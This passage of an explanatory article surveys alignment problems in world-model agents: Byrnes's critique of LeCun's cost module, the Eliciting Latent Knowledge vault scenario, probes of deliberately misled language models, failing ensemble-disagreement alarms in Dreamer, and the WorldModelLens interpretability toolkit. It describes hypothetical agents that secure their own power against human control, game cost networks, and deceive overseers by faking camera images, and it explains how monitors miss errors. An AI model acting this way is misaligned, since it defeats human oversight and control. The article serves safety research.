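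Keeping the cost module fixed can also cause errors if the world model continues to learn. The latent states may change meaning, as they did in Nijjer's experiments, and the fixed module would then score them incorrectly.

### Byrnes's objection

In a 2023 reply to LeCun, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the proposal leaves open how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an agent controllable or kind. In his paper, LeCun suggests ingredients such as pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company, but gives no procedure for computing them.

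Some of these drives could work against human control. An agent penalized for low battery charge has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Byrnes does not think removing hunger, pain and curiosity would be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep running and acquire resources. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

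The social drives have a different problem, because they depend on two networks generalising beyond their training data. To make LeCun's suggestion concrete, Byrnes imagines that people rate video frames on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. That network then has to score situations that nobody labelled, and the critic has to score plans that nobody has tried.

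Search makes both tasks harder because it selects whatever has a low cost, including situations that the networks score wrongly. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent learns that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts making its own and discovers that certain strange textures lower the cost even further. The same selection effect makes a planner favour actions whose value it overestimates, but in Byrnes's example the error is in the objective.

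Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, since people can be kind, and also sees a benefit in keeping the modules separate. In such an agent, researchers know which data structure is the world model and which is the value function, where each is stored and how training changes it, even if they can't read the contents. They can therefore intervene in ways that a less structured system would not allow. However, the labels can be misleading, because an actor or critic may contain predictions and plans of its own.

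*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet these objections. In the same discussion, its author proposed that the world model should learn slowly, so that interpretability tools and people can keep up with changes in its latent states. Slow learning would help with the problem of latent states drifting while the cost module stays fixed, but it doesn't settle what the cost should be.

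LeCun and Byrnes therefore agree that the cost function matters and is hard to get right, but they disagree about whether normal engineering will be enough. Experiments on MuZero, Dreamer and LeWM provide little evidence on this question because their objectives are simple, such as winning a game or matching an image. But they do show that even a simple objective can go wrong in latent space, as Wang and colleagues found with latent distance to a goal.

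### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examine the problem of reading a model's latent state. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its learned predictor takes past camera images and a series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A planner tests many series of actions with the predictor and picks one whose predicted images look good to people, with the diamond still in its place.

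If a plan leads to a thief taking the diamond and putting a photograph of it in front of the camera, the predicted images would look as if the diamond were still there. But the model may have had to represent the theft to predict those images, so its latent state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. Dreamer's decoder would not help reveal this, because it reconstructs what the camera shows.

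The obvious remedy is to train another network, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the latent state. People supply the answers for training. But two very different reporters could result:

- A direct translator finds out what the latent state implies about the diamond and reports that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted images and reports that.

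| Situation | Predicted images | Diamond in the vault? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty stand | No | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score, and testing them on held-out examples of the same kinds would not tell them apart. Adding cases like the last one makes the problem worse if people label them, because those labels are wrong. With five such cases among 1,000 examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995, so training favours the human simulator.

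Most probes of Dreamer and similar models avoided this problem because a simulator supplied the true labels, such as the full map of a maze. Outside a simulator, labels come from people and sensors, which can both be fooled.

Using a linear probe as the reporter doesn't fully solve the problem either. Dreamer's reconstruction loss should make "a diamond is visible" fairly easy to read from the latent state, but whether the real diamond is still there may be encoded in a more complicated way, or not at all. A probe trained on people's labels could easily learn to detect only whether a diamond is visible. MuZero may not represent the theft at all if its reward depends only on what the camera records.

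### Attempts to get the truthful readout

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers many possible remedies and looks for a case where each fails. One is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a person is more complicated than reporting the facts. This fails if the model's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. Another is to give the people who label the data more sensors or AI assistants. They can then judge more cases correctly, but a sufficiently capable system might still find plans whose consequences they can't judge.

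Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting a method if they can describe any plausible way for it to produce a human simulator. Their counterexamples show that the methods offer no guarantee, not that they would usually fail. For a moderately capable agent whose latent states correspond well to ordinary physical variables, a direct translator might be the simpler solution and training might find it.

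Some later experiments on language models are encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer, often even for questions harder than those used to train the probes. A simple readout can thus track what a model represents even when its output is false. But the researchers had correct labels for training the probes and had deliberately trained the models to make the errors, neither of which would be true for a vault system that had discovered the photograph trick by planning.

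Other researchers have tried to do without labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's activations for a readout whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. If "the diamond is in the vault" gets 0.9, then "the diamond is not in the vault" should get 0.1. Consistency alone cannot separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because the beliefs of a person fooled by a photograph can be consistent too. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can pick up other features, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

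### Alarms based on disagreement

An overseer may be able to notice that a latent state is unfamiliar without knowing what it means. A common method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, to make the same prediction. They start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree where they had little. With $M$ networks and predictions $\mu_i$, a simple measure of disagreement is the variance

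$$u=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

If five networks predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, then $u$ is 0.004. If they predict 0.5, 3.0, 1.2, 4.1 and 2.2, then $u$ is about 1.63, and the alarm should go off. Disagreement between the networks is different from randomness in the outcome. Before a familiar coin is tossed, all five networks should predict even odds, so they agree even though the outcome is uncertain.

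In the interview with Manyika, LeCun also says that future systems should predict how reliable their predictions are. He wants this mainly for curiosity, so that the agent tries actions whose outcomes are uncertain and learns from the results. An overseer would often want the agent to stop or ask for help instead. Both uses require the estimated uncertainty to rise when the model is wrong.

Berger and colleagues tested whether it does in Dreamer's recurrent state-space model. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks (Cartpole, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker), with five training runs per task. One version of the model had a continuous stochastic part, as in the first Dreamer, and another had a discrete one, as in DreamerV2 and later versions. An ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state.

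For each trained agent, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, they unrolled the model for 50 steps while the agent's policy chose the actions. They then decoded the latent states into body positions and compared these with the results of applying the same actions in the simulator.

The errors grew during the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. When the model received a real observation at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar states improved.

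Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor: the model's predictions move back towards latent states that were common in training, even when the real environment does not. Disagreement then fails as a warning. In a made-up example, training covered latent states near 0, disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's distance from 0, and the real state stays at 10. If the model starts at 10 and wrongly halves the state at each step, disagreement falls from 1 to 0.5 after one step, while the prediction's error grows from 0 to 5.

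| Step | Real state | Predicted state | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 8.75 |

By step 3, all the networks make the same prediction from a state of 1.25, and that prediction may be correct. But the environment is not in that state, and the ensemble cannot detect this because it only checks one step at a time.

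By contrast, in a similar running task, an ensemble model that worked directly on body positions and velocities made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar state. The disagreement among its predictions stayed high, correctly indicating that they were unreliable. Methods that use disagreement to limit the damage from model errors may therefore transfer poorly from such models to Dreamer.

The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar states are often successful ones, because a trained agent performs well much of the time. The model may thus predict that a robot about to fall will run normally again. This is a problem for an overseer because the forecast looks familiar, includes a high predicted reward and triggers no alarm.

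Part of the fall in disagreement may come from how the researchers chose the starting states, since extreme values of any fluctuating quantity tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This can't explain why errors grew while disagreement fell, or why disagreement stayed flat from familiar states. The evidence for the attractor itself is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They suspect the attractor comes from how such models learn their latent states, in which case a better ensemble would not be enough to fix it.

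An overseer could make better use of the alarm by recording its highest value in a rollout. In the made-up example, the overseer would then distrust the whole forecast because the alarm reached 1.00 at step 0. This would catch rollouts that begin in unfamiliar states, but not errors that build up in rollouts from familiar states. Checking disagreement again after each real observation would also help, although by then the agent has already acted.

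### A common toolkit for world models

Many of these checks need code that extracts encoded states, runs rollouts and measures the effects of edits. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that researchers keep rewriting this code for each architecture. Their open-source toolkit, WorldModelLens, provides one interface across architectures.

Every model needs an adapter with four functions, which encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state and sample from the stochastic part. The adapter also specifies which of five optional parts the model has: a decoder, a reward head, a continuation head, an actor and a critic. An analysis written for this interface can run on any model with the required parts. Researchers can record latent states, generate rollouts, or replay a recorded episode with one state changed and measure the effect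 on the predicted future.

| Architecture | Optional parts in its adapter | Published demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | All five | None |
| PlaNet | Decoder, reward | None |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, actor, critic | None |
| IRIS | Decoder, reward, continuation | None |
| Decision Transformer | Actor | None |
| I-JEPA | None | Analysis of image predictions, running time |
| MuZero | No adapter | None |

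Adapters also exist for the first two versions of Dreamer and for an early world model from 2018, again without results. The only demonstration uses I-JEPA, a model that predicts latent representations of hidden parts of an image. I-JEPA has no actions or reward, so the demonstration does not test the functions most relevant to overseeing an agent.

Challagundla and colleagues ranked image patches by I-JEPA's attention weights and by how much each patch affected the model's predictions. They found no detectable relation between the two rankings in three of the four layers they examined, and only modest agreement in the other. An overseer who used attention weights to explain a prediction would often point to the wrong part of the image.

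The basic methods of language-model interpretability, including probes and activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another), also apply to world models, but the software for them often does not. TransformerLens, a widely used library for language models, is designed for transformers that process a series of tokens. It has no built-in way to represent actions, environment steps, imagined rollouts, or latent states that combine continuous and discrete parts. More general libraries such as Captum, NNsight and Penzai give access to a network's activations or measure what influenced its output, but have no built-in support for rollouts or for replaying an episode with an edit.

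WorldModelLens scores a patch by how much of the original result it restores:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the clean run scores 10, the corrupted run 2 and the patched run 8, the patch restores 75% of the lost score. The toolkit limits this result to between 0% and 100%, so a harmful patch that lowers the score from 2 to 0 gets 0% instead of −25%, the same as a patch with no effect. Anyone testing a correction to an agent would need the unrestricted number.

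The toolkit may be fast enough to leave running while an agent works. In preliminary measurements, one step of I-JEPA took 203 milliseconds without the toolkit and 227 milliseconds, about 12% longer, with the recording points in place but inactive. Recording every activation took 1,360 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long as running without the toolkit. A monitor that records only a few latent states should take somewhere between the last two times.

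The software is still at an early stage, and some adapters reimplement an architecture instead of loading its published weights. Results from those adapters would apply to the reimplementation, whose learned latent states may differ from the original agent's.

MuZero would only partly fit the interface. Its representation and dynamics networks match the functions for encoding and advancing a state, and its reward, value and policy outputs match three of the optional parts. But the toolkit stores a plan as a single sequence of states, while MuZero's search produces a tree with visit counts. Standard MuZero also has no equivalent of the toolkit's measure of surprise, which is the divergence between posterior and prior.
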